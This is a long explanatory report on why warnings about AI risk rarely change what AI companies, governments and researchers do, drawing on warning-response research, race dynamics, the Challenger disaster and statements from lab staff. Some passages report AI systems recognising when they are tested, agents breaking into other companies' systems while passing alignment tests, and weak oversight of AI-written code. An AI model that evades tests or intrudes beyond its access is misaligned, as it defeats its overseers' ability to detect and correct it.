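# Why warnings about AI safety often fail to change what companies, governments and researchers do

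## What is a safety warning, and what would it mean to heed one?

Researchers have warned for more than a decade that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do catastrophic harm, and some of them think it could cause human extinction. Many of the people they warned have kept building it or chosen not to regulate it. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023, for example, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories that day. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run three of the leading frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. All three companies went on to train more capable models. In September 2026, a psychologist writing in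 Down To Earth was still asking why people who believe AI could cause extinction keep building it.

Whether these three men ignored the warning they had signed depends on what counts as a warning and on how much a person must do to heed it.

### Warning and heeding

In this report, a safety warning is a claim by someone with relevant knowledge that an AI system or a course of development could cause serious harm. The person may make the claim publicly or inside an organisation, and explicitly or implicitly asks somebody to act.

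Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, find that warnings about war combine, in varying proportions, claims about what may happen, why it matters to the recipient, and what to do. The May 2023 statement is strong on the first two but contains almost nothing about what to do. "Mitigating" a risk could mean hiring a safety team or closing the company, so no signatory can easily break their word. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, also distinguish warnings from mere signs of danger. A test in which a model deceives its users is a sign, and it becomes a warning when someone who understands the result tells someone who could act on it.

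Someone heeds a warning when they change a decision because of it and give up something significant by doing so. Signing a letter or agreeing in an interview doesn't count, because neither requires much sacrifice. A company that postpones a model because its data centre is late hasn't heeded a warning either, since the warning didn't cause the delay.

Scholars of intelligence use a less demanding standard. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the binary*, counts a warning as fully successful when decision-makers receive it in time, are receptive to it, comprehend the outcome and understand that they must consider what to do. American agencies met that standard when they warned of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, because the Biden administration accepted the warning, even though the invasion went ahead. Ikani also allows decision-makers to dismiss a warning if they do so on substance. A chief executive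 who studies the case for a pause and rejects it on the merits therefore meets Ikani's standard without heeding the warning. Failing to heed a warning is not necessarily wrong, though it is easy to assume that it is.

Whether a warning has been heeded also depends on what the people who gave it wanted. The organisers of the May 2023 statement wanted to "open up discussion" and to make it common knowledge that many experts took the danger seriously. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice in public without seeming eccentric. The statement arguably did this. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also calls for the same level of effort that the world has put into the risk of nuclear war, and it is hard to say that the statement achieved that.

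Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Many of the warnings rest on the fear that nobody knows how to do this for systems more capable than people. A race dynamic is a situation in which each developer or country keeps going because it expects its rivals to. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) models AI development as a game in which every player gains by continuing whatever the others do, all would be better off if all held back, and nobody can enforce restraint. This is a preliminary working paper by a single author, and its numerical comparisons with nuclear arms control deserve caution, but the game is standard in the study of social dilemmas. A developer in such a race could fully accept a warning and still continue, because holding back alone would leave it worse off.

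### From warning to action

Students of war and genocide prevention met the gap between warning and response long before AI researchers did. George and Holl (1997), in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, wrote that specialists in preventive diplomacy disagreed about much but all agreed that early warning was important. Early warning turned out not to be enough. Meyer, Otto and colleagues (2010), in *Recasting the Warning-Response Problem*, reviewed the debate about armed conflict within states. In a summary emailed to a fellow specialist, Patrick Meier, they complained that scholars had concentrated on better prediction and neglected the conditions under which policy-makers notice, accept, prioritise and respond to a warning. They proposed to study warning as an attempt at persuasion. *Warning research*, a broad review of psychological research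 on how individuals react to warnings, divides the process into a similar sequence of noticing, encoding, comprehending and complying.

For decisions about AI it helps to cut the process into six steps. Each of them has stopped warnings in other fields.

1. The warning reaches someone who can decide. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when, as Ikani notes, effective military action may no longer have been feasible.
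2. That person understands it. Meyer (2020), in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, found that warnings were too often vague or hedged. He cites a Reuters investigation which suggests that British scientists could have spelled out the probable deaths from COVID-19 earlier.
3. The person believes it. Paris and Berlin doubted the American warnings about Ukraine in 2022, largely because they remembered the false intelligence about Iraq. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded and had to get out overland.
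4. The person ranks it above other business. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001 the American leadership had made missile defence the centrepiece of its security policy, and warnings about al-Qaida did not displace it.
5. The person decides to act. Israeli leaders had warning of the 1973 Yom Kippur War, but mobilising would have hurt the economy and might have encouraged Egypt and Syria to prepare for war.
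6. The organisation carries out the decision. Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, whose own list of stages ends with implementation, observed that governments had yet to put into full effect many of the lessons of the 2008 financial crisis.

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were clearly past the first two steps in May 2023. They professed the third, and the statement they signed was more or less the fourth. So either the warning stopped at the fifth step, or their belief was weaker than their signatures suggest, or they thought that continuing to build was the right response. A more forceful open letter might still move a legislator who has never heard the argument, because he is at an earlier step than they were.

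According to Meyer, many experts, including the British epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, are content to be "heard and understood" and do not press anyone to accept, prioritise and act on their advice. Another British scientist, Jonathan Ball, said of COVID-19 that with hindsight he and his colleagues should perhaps have gone on television and frightened people.

A little arithmetic shows why warnings can fail often even when no step looks especially bad. Take a warning that has already reached the right desk and has the other five steps ahead of it, and give it an 80% chance at each:

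0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, about a third of such warnings end in action. Including the first step, also at 80%, lowers the figure to 26%. If reformers perfected one of the five steps and left the others alone, the share would rise only from a third to 41%. For 90% of warnings to end in action, each of the five steps would have to work about 98% of the time.

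The 80% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these chances for AI. Multiplying them to get 33% also assumes that the steps are independent, which they are not. Suppose there are a hundred warnings and five steps, each of which would stop twenty of them. Eighty warnings get through if every step would stop the same twenty, and none get through if each would stop a different twenty. An 80% chance at every step could therefore produce any overall result from 0 to 80%.

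Personal trust helps a warning at several steps. Meyer found that the most effective warners tended to know the decision-makers already, share their broad political outlook and have a good record. Other things help at one step and hurt at another. Ikani points out that analysts who simplify a finding to persuade may lose accuracy. A recommendation makes a warning easier to act on, but a warner who recommends something politically unthinkable loses credibility. This is a problem for anyone who believes that the right policy is to stop building the most advanced AI.

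Later steps can also affect earlier ones. Meyer compared six cases of under- and over-reaction and hypothesised that decision-makers with strong preferences about the outcome tend to misread the threat. His example is the credit rating agencies before 2008, which gave inflated ratings to the products that earned them a large share of their income. If he is right, what people stand to lose by acting (step five) affects whether they believe the warning (step three), and asking them whether they believe it may not reveal the step at which it failed.

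### The main public warnings, 2014 to 2025

Five public warnings come up again and again in arguments about AI. They asked for quite different things.

- 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people. He argued that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, and that very different goals would lead such a machine to seek similar means. He asked mainly for research on how to control it before anyone built it. The idea has circulated among AI researchers ever since. Altman recommended the book in 2015, the year in which he co-founded OpenAI.
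- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. No frontier developer stopped. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. At the end of 2025 Dasdan could still write that voluntary pauses had failed to materialise.
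- May 2023: The signatories of the extinction statement asked for a global priority and named no measure. The British government held the first international summit on AI safety that November, and the companies kept building.
- June 2024: Thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, most of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create anonymous channels to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against staff who go public when those channels fail. California passed a law in September 2025 that protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. Whether the letter brought that about is hard to say.
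- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports it. No such prohibition followed: eleven months later the writer in Down To Earth still described a world without binding rules, dependent on the goodwill of a few companies.

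The number of signatures on a warning is a poor guide to whether it was heeded. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 names on the October statement at its launch, and the Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Richard Branson. These counts measure how far the warning reached, which is the first of the six steps.

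The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement that named no measure, but not the request for a six-month pause or the call for a prohibition. Five documents are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would be expected if people agree easily to general statements and grow more careful as the requested measures become more demanding. It would also be expected if they accept the danger but think a pause is a bad remedy. Hundreds of AI employees signed a further call for a slowdown in July 2026.

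### When the fault lies in the warning

Some warnings do not deserve to get through all six steps. A decision-maker may leave a warning unheeded because it is unconvincing or mistaken, and in that case stopping it at the third step is sensible.

Research on war supports this explanation. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) says Christoph Meyer was puzzled by the frequent claim that leaders had ignored plentiful, timely, high-quality warnings of disasters such as the Rwandan genocide, and wondered whether everyone could have ignored warnings that good. He and his co-authors concluded that the usual accounts put too much blame on a lack of political will, meaning decision-makers' willingness to make sacrifices to reduce a risk. In *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) argue that earlier research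 over-counted warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most of the analytical reports on foreign countries were not clearly presented as warnings, or the alarming part was hedged or buried. Meyer reports that even the celebrated early warnings about Rwanda lacked specificity and credibility when read closely.

Acting on a bad warning also does harm. In 2009 the World Health Organization judged the spread of swine flu correctly but was slow to recognise that the virus was no more lethal than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted. In 2010 European aviation authorities closed northern European airspace because of volcanic ash from Iceland. Average daily flights fell by more than 80% in three days, and the closure disrupted the plans of 10 million passengers and cost the industry over $1.7 billion. The authorities then changed how they measured the ash and let flights resume.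 Meyer fears that a policy of warning more often and responding more readily would lead to over-reaction and finally to paralysis. False alarms also make people less likely to believe later warnings, as the French and German reaction to the warnings about Ukraine shows.

A warning that works tends to look like a false alarm afterwards, because the harm never arrives. A long list of predicted disasters that did not happen may therefore include successful warnings as well as foolish ones, so its length alone is not enough to discredit the people who gave them.

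There is no track record for warnings of extinction from AI, because if one proved right, nobody would be left to learn from it. According to Meyer, people can judge a warning before the event only by how confident experts are in the evidence and how reliable their theories have been. Warnings about a new threat do badly on the second criterion because nobody has had a chance to test the theories. AI researchers also disagree with one another, so a government adviser who reads the arguments and remains unpersuaded need not be foolish or corrupt.

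We can ask that such an adviser read the warnings before dismissing them. Ikani's condition is that a warning be dismissed on its substance, and we can partly check this by finding out whether somebody was responsible for answering it and gave reasons that others could examine. Meyer, though sympathetic to decision-makers, wants their justifications for inaction treated with "a healthy dose of scepticism", and wants them to question experts who bring reassuring news as closely as those who bring alarming news. It is more plausible that the warning failed to convince people who never endorsed it, such as Meta's executives, whose absence from the May 2023 statement its organisers remarked on, but this is a poor explanation for Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who told the public that the danger was real.

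## Why do AI companies carry on when their own leaders accept the warnings?

### What the people in charge believe

In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going really badly at 25% in September 2025, but he has since turned against such figures. Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* reports that he told CNN a year later that a bare percentage sounds like a roll of the dice, whereas the outcome depends on what the industry does. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said the probability of something bad happening is very low if companies build AI in the right way and very high if they build it in the wrong way. It is less clear which way he thinks they are building it now,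 though he published an essay that same weekend asking the whole industry to slow down.

Some critics suspect that executives exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to bring in rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that these leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote, and that experts with no ties to the companies are just as concerned. Altman's blog post supports him. According to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic plans to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weaker evidence of sincerity, because companies about to sell shares tend to list every danger they can think of in case shareholders sue over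 an omission.

On 8 September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training a model. In posts on X, reproduced in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026), he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and said that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He added that senior people tone this down for the press but admit their fear in private. The first post passed 150 million views within two days, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

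Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that many people at OpenAI have not really taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they believe that nobody else will act responsibly and so they must build advanced AI first. If he is right, better evidence of danger might change minds at OpenAI but would do much less at Anthropic, where people already believe the warnings and would need some reason to think that stopping would help.

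Jacob Coxon gave up money to say this. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left Anthropic after four months, and that its staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares. Four months is also a short time to get to know a company, and Coxon told the news site Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. His complaint was mostly that people under pressure to race will eventually cut corners.

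Two of his senior colleagues publicly agreed with him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning the superintelligence that might result. Samuel Marks, who works at Anthropic on methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, wrote that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. When asked why developers continue, he cited commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible developers.

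Anthropic answered that it was building models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to an opinion column in TechCentral.ie. That may well be true, but it hardly addresses the warning, because Hubinger and Coxon were both talking about systems that do not exist yet. Coxon told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that Coxon had been criticising the industry and not Anthropic, although Coxon had in fact named both companies. Nate Soares, co-author of a 2025 book on the danger of superhuman AI, writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) that Coxon disavowed Amodei's reading almost immediately.

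### The race argument

Suppose there are two firms. The leader of one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% whether or not his own firm continues, because one firm racing ahead is enough to cause it. He puts it at 5% if both slow down and take more care.

| | Rival continues | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| His firm continues | 20% | 20% |
| His firm slows down | 20% | 5% |

He expects the rival to continue. If he slows down alone, the risk stays at 20% and he loses his customers and some of his best engineers. So he continues, the rival's leader reasons the same way, and both face a 20% risk when they could have faced 5%.

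Yet a leader who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would slow down, in case the rival did too. In the table, slowing down never raises the risk, and it lowers the risk by 15 percentage points if both companies slow down. A leader who continues must have another reason, such as profit, the benefits of the technology, or a belief that it matters who develops it first.

Anthropic has argued that it does matter. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* quotes the company's statement of June 2026 that a slowdown which "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. To put this into the example, suppose that the rival is careless and that the risk rises to 25% if our leader leaves the field to it. Stopping alone now makes things worse by five points. But the rival might follow his example, and he has to weigh that too. Call the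 chance of this *q*. If he slows down, the risk is

5% × *q* + 25% × (1 − *q*)

and this is lower than 20% whenever *q* is above a quarter. If he thinks the rival only slightly more careless, so that the risk without him is 22%, he should slow down at any *q* above about 12%. If he thinks it very careless and puts the risk at 35%, he needs *q* to be above a half.

The safety case for continuing depends on two estimates: how much more dangerous the rival is, and how unlikely it is to stop if the company does. Leaders seldom state either. Both are easy to get wrong in one's own favor, since most people think they are more careful than their competitors. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, with more emphasis on safety. Musk started xAI in 2023, complaining about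 the companies already in the field. Each time, people worried about a race added another company to it. If five developers all continue because each believes it is the most careful, at most one of them is right. For the least careful of the five, the same argument is a reason to stop, because stopping would leave the work to developers who would do it better.

### Would stopping alone change anything?

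By spring 2022, Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, but kept it from the public, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic's restraint gained a few months at most, as one would expect from the race argument. But Google's managers reacted to ChatGPT with a "code red" and hurried out their own chatbot. ChatGPT's launch clearly made Google move faster, so it would be odd if holding back a launch could never slow rivals down.

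One firm's withdrawal could matter even if it reduced the risk only slightly. Cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%, for example, would save 80 million lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. A leader who says that stopping alone would make little difference may be right and still have a strong reason to stop. His argument justifies carrying on only if stopping would make almost no difference or would increase the risk.

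If one AI company stopped, the effect could be negative. Investors and engineers would move to the remaining firms and might strengthen them, and the company would lose whatever influence it had over the others. Amodei adds that if American companies don't build the technology, other countries will, including authoritarian ones. Even Coxon accepts part of this argument. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* describes his conclusion that building human-level or superhuman AI is not responsible, however earnest the safety work, unless governments intervene or the industry slows down together.

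Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that people doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some of their work in the summer of 2026 after their models broke into real systems, so a company can evidently stop some things without waiting for a treaty. But those pauses lasted only a few weeks, so we can infer little from them about what would happen if one of the companies stopped for years.

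Leaders gain a good deal from believing that it is useless for one company to stop alone. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, which would make a 1% stake worth $20 billion. The belief also lets a person who is frightened of the technology go on building it with a clear conscience. Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. The conditions here strongly favour it, because the evidence is uncertain, the stakes are enormous, and colleagues who might object also own shares in the company. Amodei has seen the danger himself, and Quartz notes that he calls the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in one of his essays.

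Leaders can have a financial interest in believing they ought to build AI and still be right. Alexander's point about sincerity doesn't settle the matter either. Altman feared AI before he could profit from it, but fearing AI is different from believing one ought to build it. Soares suggests a better test, looking at what else the leaders do. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than the competition, but he is sure that anyone who does so must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that force them to.

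The record on that test is mixed. Amodei supports federal regulation and wants governments to work towards a speed limit on AI progress, but he opposes a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. When CBS asked Amodei whether the company would stop releasing more advanced models, he said that slowing down "doesn't mean that". OpenAI's chief scientist wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. Yet Altman had recently joined other technology executives at a meeting of G20 ministers where, as TechCentral.ie points out, the American government was urging other countries to leave AI alone.

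### The companies' own case

Down To Earth points out that, besides citing the race to build AI, the companies say that the benefits outweigh the risks and that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it.

Amodei told CBS that it "doesn't sit right" with him to give up the medical cures that AI could bring. This is a serious argument, because people could die during a delay whom AI would have saved. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The leader in the two-firm example expects a joint slowdown to lower it by 15 points, so by his estimate any delay of less than twenty years would save lives overall.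 The promise of cures is therefore a good reason to hurry only for someone who thinks that the risk is small or that extra time would do little to reduce it.

The argument about learning is that researchers cannot study how a very capable system deceives or disobeys until they have one capable enough to do it. OpenAI therefore practises what it calls iterative deployment, in which it releases each model, sees what goes wrong and corrects it in the next. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic similarly argued that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Marks wrote that present methods can only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. He described the industry's tentative plan as building an AI that can align its successors better than people can align today's systems, and that plan requires very capable AI.

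This argument justifies building such systems at some point, but it does not show that they have to come quickly, since a company could spend two years studying the models it already has. It also assumes that developers notice when something has gone wrong, because they learn little from errors they miss. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York City Council in October 2026 that their ability to notice is poor and getting worse. As an example, he said that the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems that July had reasonable-looking scores on their alignment tests, and that OpenAI took days to find out what they were doing (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*).

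The companies also claim that a leading firm that cares about safety can influence the others. Amodei has spoken of Anthropic becoming the "pre-eminent company" so that it can pull the rest of the industry along. There is some evidence for this. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must have before it trains or releases more dangerous models, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published comparable frameworks. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators almost as soon as Amodei had announced it. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its next model, and Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models in the same month that their leaders agreed to slow down.

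### Promises that gave way

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that date.

Ten months later both men resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never delivered the 20%. Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do. Competition was probably not the only cause, because Sutskever's position had been awkward since he voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023. But one would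 expect the team to run short of compute in a company that needed the same chips to serve its customers and train its next model.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, since the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company doubled its compute every year, the team's share would fall to 2.5% of the total by July 2026, even if OpenAI kept the promise exactly.

Anthropic's case is clearer because the company explained its decision. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

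Anthropic defended dropping its pledge mostly with the race argument. It said that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave no clear answer, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet its strictest requirements without help from the rest of the industry. It promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports in place of the pledge.

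A company that knows it will not keep a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to break it quietly. But the old pledge was meant to bind the company even when keeping it was hard. A promise to pause only from a comfortable lead no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. OpenAI had already moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each company relaxes its standards because the other has, or might, both companies' standards can fall a long way without anyone deciding that they should.

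Conditional promises can also work in the other direction. In the two-firm example, each leader would be content to slow down if he knew the other was doing the same. A pledge of "we will if you will" could get them from 20% to 5%, provided each could check on the other. Amodei's offer to let in outside evaluators is therefore more useful than it looks, because it might let rivals verify a slowdown if they ever agreed on one. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), Anthropic recently said it will put safety before speed when the two conflict. It said much the same, in more detail, in 2023.

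### How a warning fades inside an organisation

A company that means to keep its promises can still lose a warning in its hierarchy. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986, after engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. The seals failed, and the seven people on board died.

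The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers had expected that gas would never damage the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it did. Vaughan found that from then on engineers and managers went through the same sequence again and again:

1. A flight or test produced a sign of danger, such as an eroded ring.
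2. The engineers formally acknowledged that the risk was greater than they had thought.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They concluded that the risk was acceptable and put this on record.
5. NASA launched the next shuttle.

The reviews were honest. In tests, a ring with more erosion than any flight had caused still sealed its joint, and there was a second ring behind the first. But NASA then took each safe return as further evidence that erosion was tolerable, and only damage worse than last time alarmed anyone. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, the engineers found that gas had blown past a primary ring. Later that year they found a joint whose primary ring had never sealed. NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it for every flight that followed. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the process by which an organisation comes to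 accept repeated departures from its safety standards. In her account, the managers broke no rules and most of them thought the shuttle fit to fly. She rejected the popular story that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule.

Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides up work and passes on information can hide a danger from the people who need to know about it, though nobody means to conceal anything. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the firm that built the boosters, advised NASA not to launch with the rings colder than 53°F. NASA's booster managers objected. Thiokol's managers then conferred in private, overruled their own engineers and recommended a launch. The senior officials who gave the final permission never heard about the argument.

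The engineers had not made their case well. They had seen gas leak past the rings at 53°F but also at 75°F, so the managers could fairly ask whether the cold had anything to do with it. The engineers left out the flights without damage, although NASA already had those records and including them would have made the warning much stronger. The presidential commission that investigated the accident included those flights and found that heat had damaged the rings on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

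Parts of what Coxon describes sound like the early stages of this. He said that models able to recognise when people are testing them once seemed like science fiction but had become a routine part of his work. He told the New York City Council that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that people "do not check it that carefully anymore". A researcher in 2021 would probably have found both alarming. But staff can also get used to something because they have studied it and found it manageable, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether that is what happened. Vaughan worked from NASA's internal records and long interviews, and nobody has had that kind of access to a frontier developer. The AI case is also harder to study because a company that finds a standard inconvenient can rewrite it, whereas NASA had to waive its own constraint, and each waiver left a record.

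Alex Turner's experience at Google DeepMind shows how a warning can fail even when nobody rejects it. He told the Council that he had tried to stop Google from signing a contract with the Pentagon that placed no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He sent 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then the laboratory's chief executive. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, as a busy executive normally would with a long document. According to Turner, they never finished evaluating the proposals, and Google signed the contract in the meantime. The warning reached the right person but had no effect, because the contract had a deadline and the review did not. Turner left in June 2026. This is one man's account, and it concerns military use rather than extinction.

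### What the staff say

In September 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, shared with Reuters video statements by current and former employees of AI companies. The speakers said that their fears were sincere and not marketing, and that the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024, described constant reorganisations. She said that before she left, the company was becoming more siloed and it was getting harder to influence the direction of the technology.

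If a company rewards employees for building, an ambitious employee has a reason not to raise an objection. Silos stop objections from reaching people outside the team, much as they did at NASA. Reorganisations may be the most harmful of the three, because they can separate an employee overnight from the manager who had learned to trust his warnings.

The witnesses describe different problems inside the companies. Campbell and Leike, who both left OpenAI in 2024, describe people who wanted to do safety work and could not get what they needed for it. Coxon, who left Anthropic two years later, describes colleagues who talk openly about the danger but carry on because of the race. Turner describes a slow bureaucracy. Current employees express similar concerns. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said that the leading companies are racing "kind of blindfolded", and Neel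 Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate of the risk of extinction, at least 10%, "ridiculously high". Both said this on camera and kept their jobs, which counts against the idea that the companies simply silence their critics.

All of this evidence comes from people who chose to speak. Palisade's witnesses volunteered their accounts to an organisation that already shared their concern. Turner and Kokotajlo appeared before the Council under subpoena, but both had already criticised the industry in public. We can conclude from these statements that such views and experiences exist inside the companies, but not how common they are. Marks claimed that senior staff in general worry more than junior staff, but he gave no figures. The evidence could overstate or understate how common concern is. Contented employees have little reason to record a video, but worried ones may stay silent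 until their shares vest or because they fear for their careers.

An anonymous survey of everyone at a company would help check these complaints. Some could also be checked against figures the companies have. If the companies do reward building over caution, their promotion records should show it, and so should the division of computing power between safety research and everything else.

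## Why do AI researchers who see the same evidence disagree?

Hubinger, Marks and Coxon accept the warnings and disagree about what to do next, but many other AI researchers do not accept the warnings. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks it is practically zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites both men and asks why experts in the same subject disagree so much.

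Sceptics may not know the arguments. They may know them but have a reason, such as a career in AI, to find them unconvincing. Or they may understand the arguments, judge them fairly and still think the world works differently. Each explanation calls for a different response. A reading list might help people who don't know the arguments but would do little about motivated reasoning, and people who really disagree about how the world works need new evidence more than further argument.

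### What researchers say when asked

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half of those who answered said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who already believed in the danger. If many sceptics declined too, the survey overstates how worried researchers are.

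A team at University College London asked an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%.

This result is compatible with the AI Impacts result, although Karanam presents it as a corrective to headlines about extinction. A researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud, because fraud is happening now. Answers to the open question show which danger people think of first, but they are little evidence of how large people think the other dangers are.

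Experts who worry about AI also disagree about which risks matter most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from a list of 24. Only 27% chose the most popular answer, weapons and cyberattacks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes extra precautions. A "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, but also $100 billion in damage, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Many experts therefore see a real chance of serious harm from AI, but a politician who asks them which harm to prevent first will get different answers.

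### Have the sceptics read the arguments?

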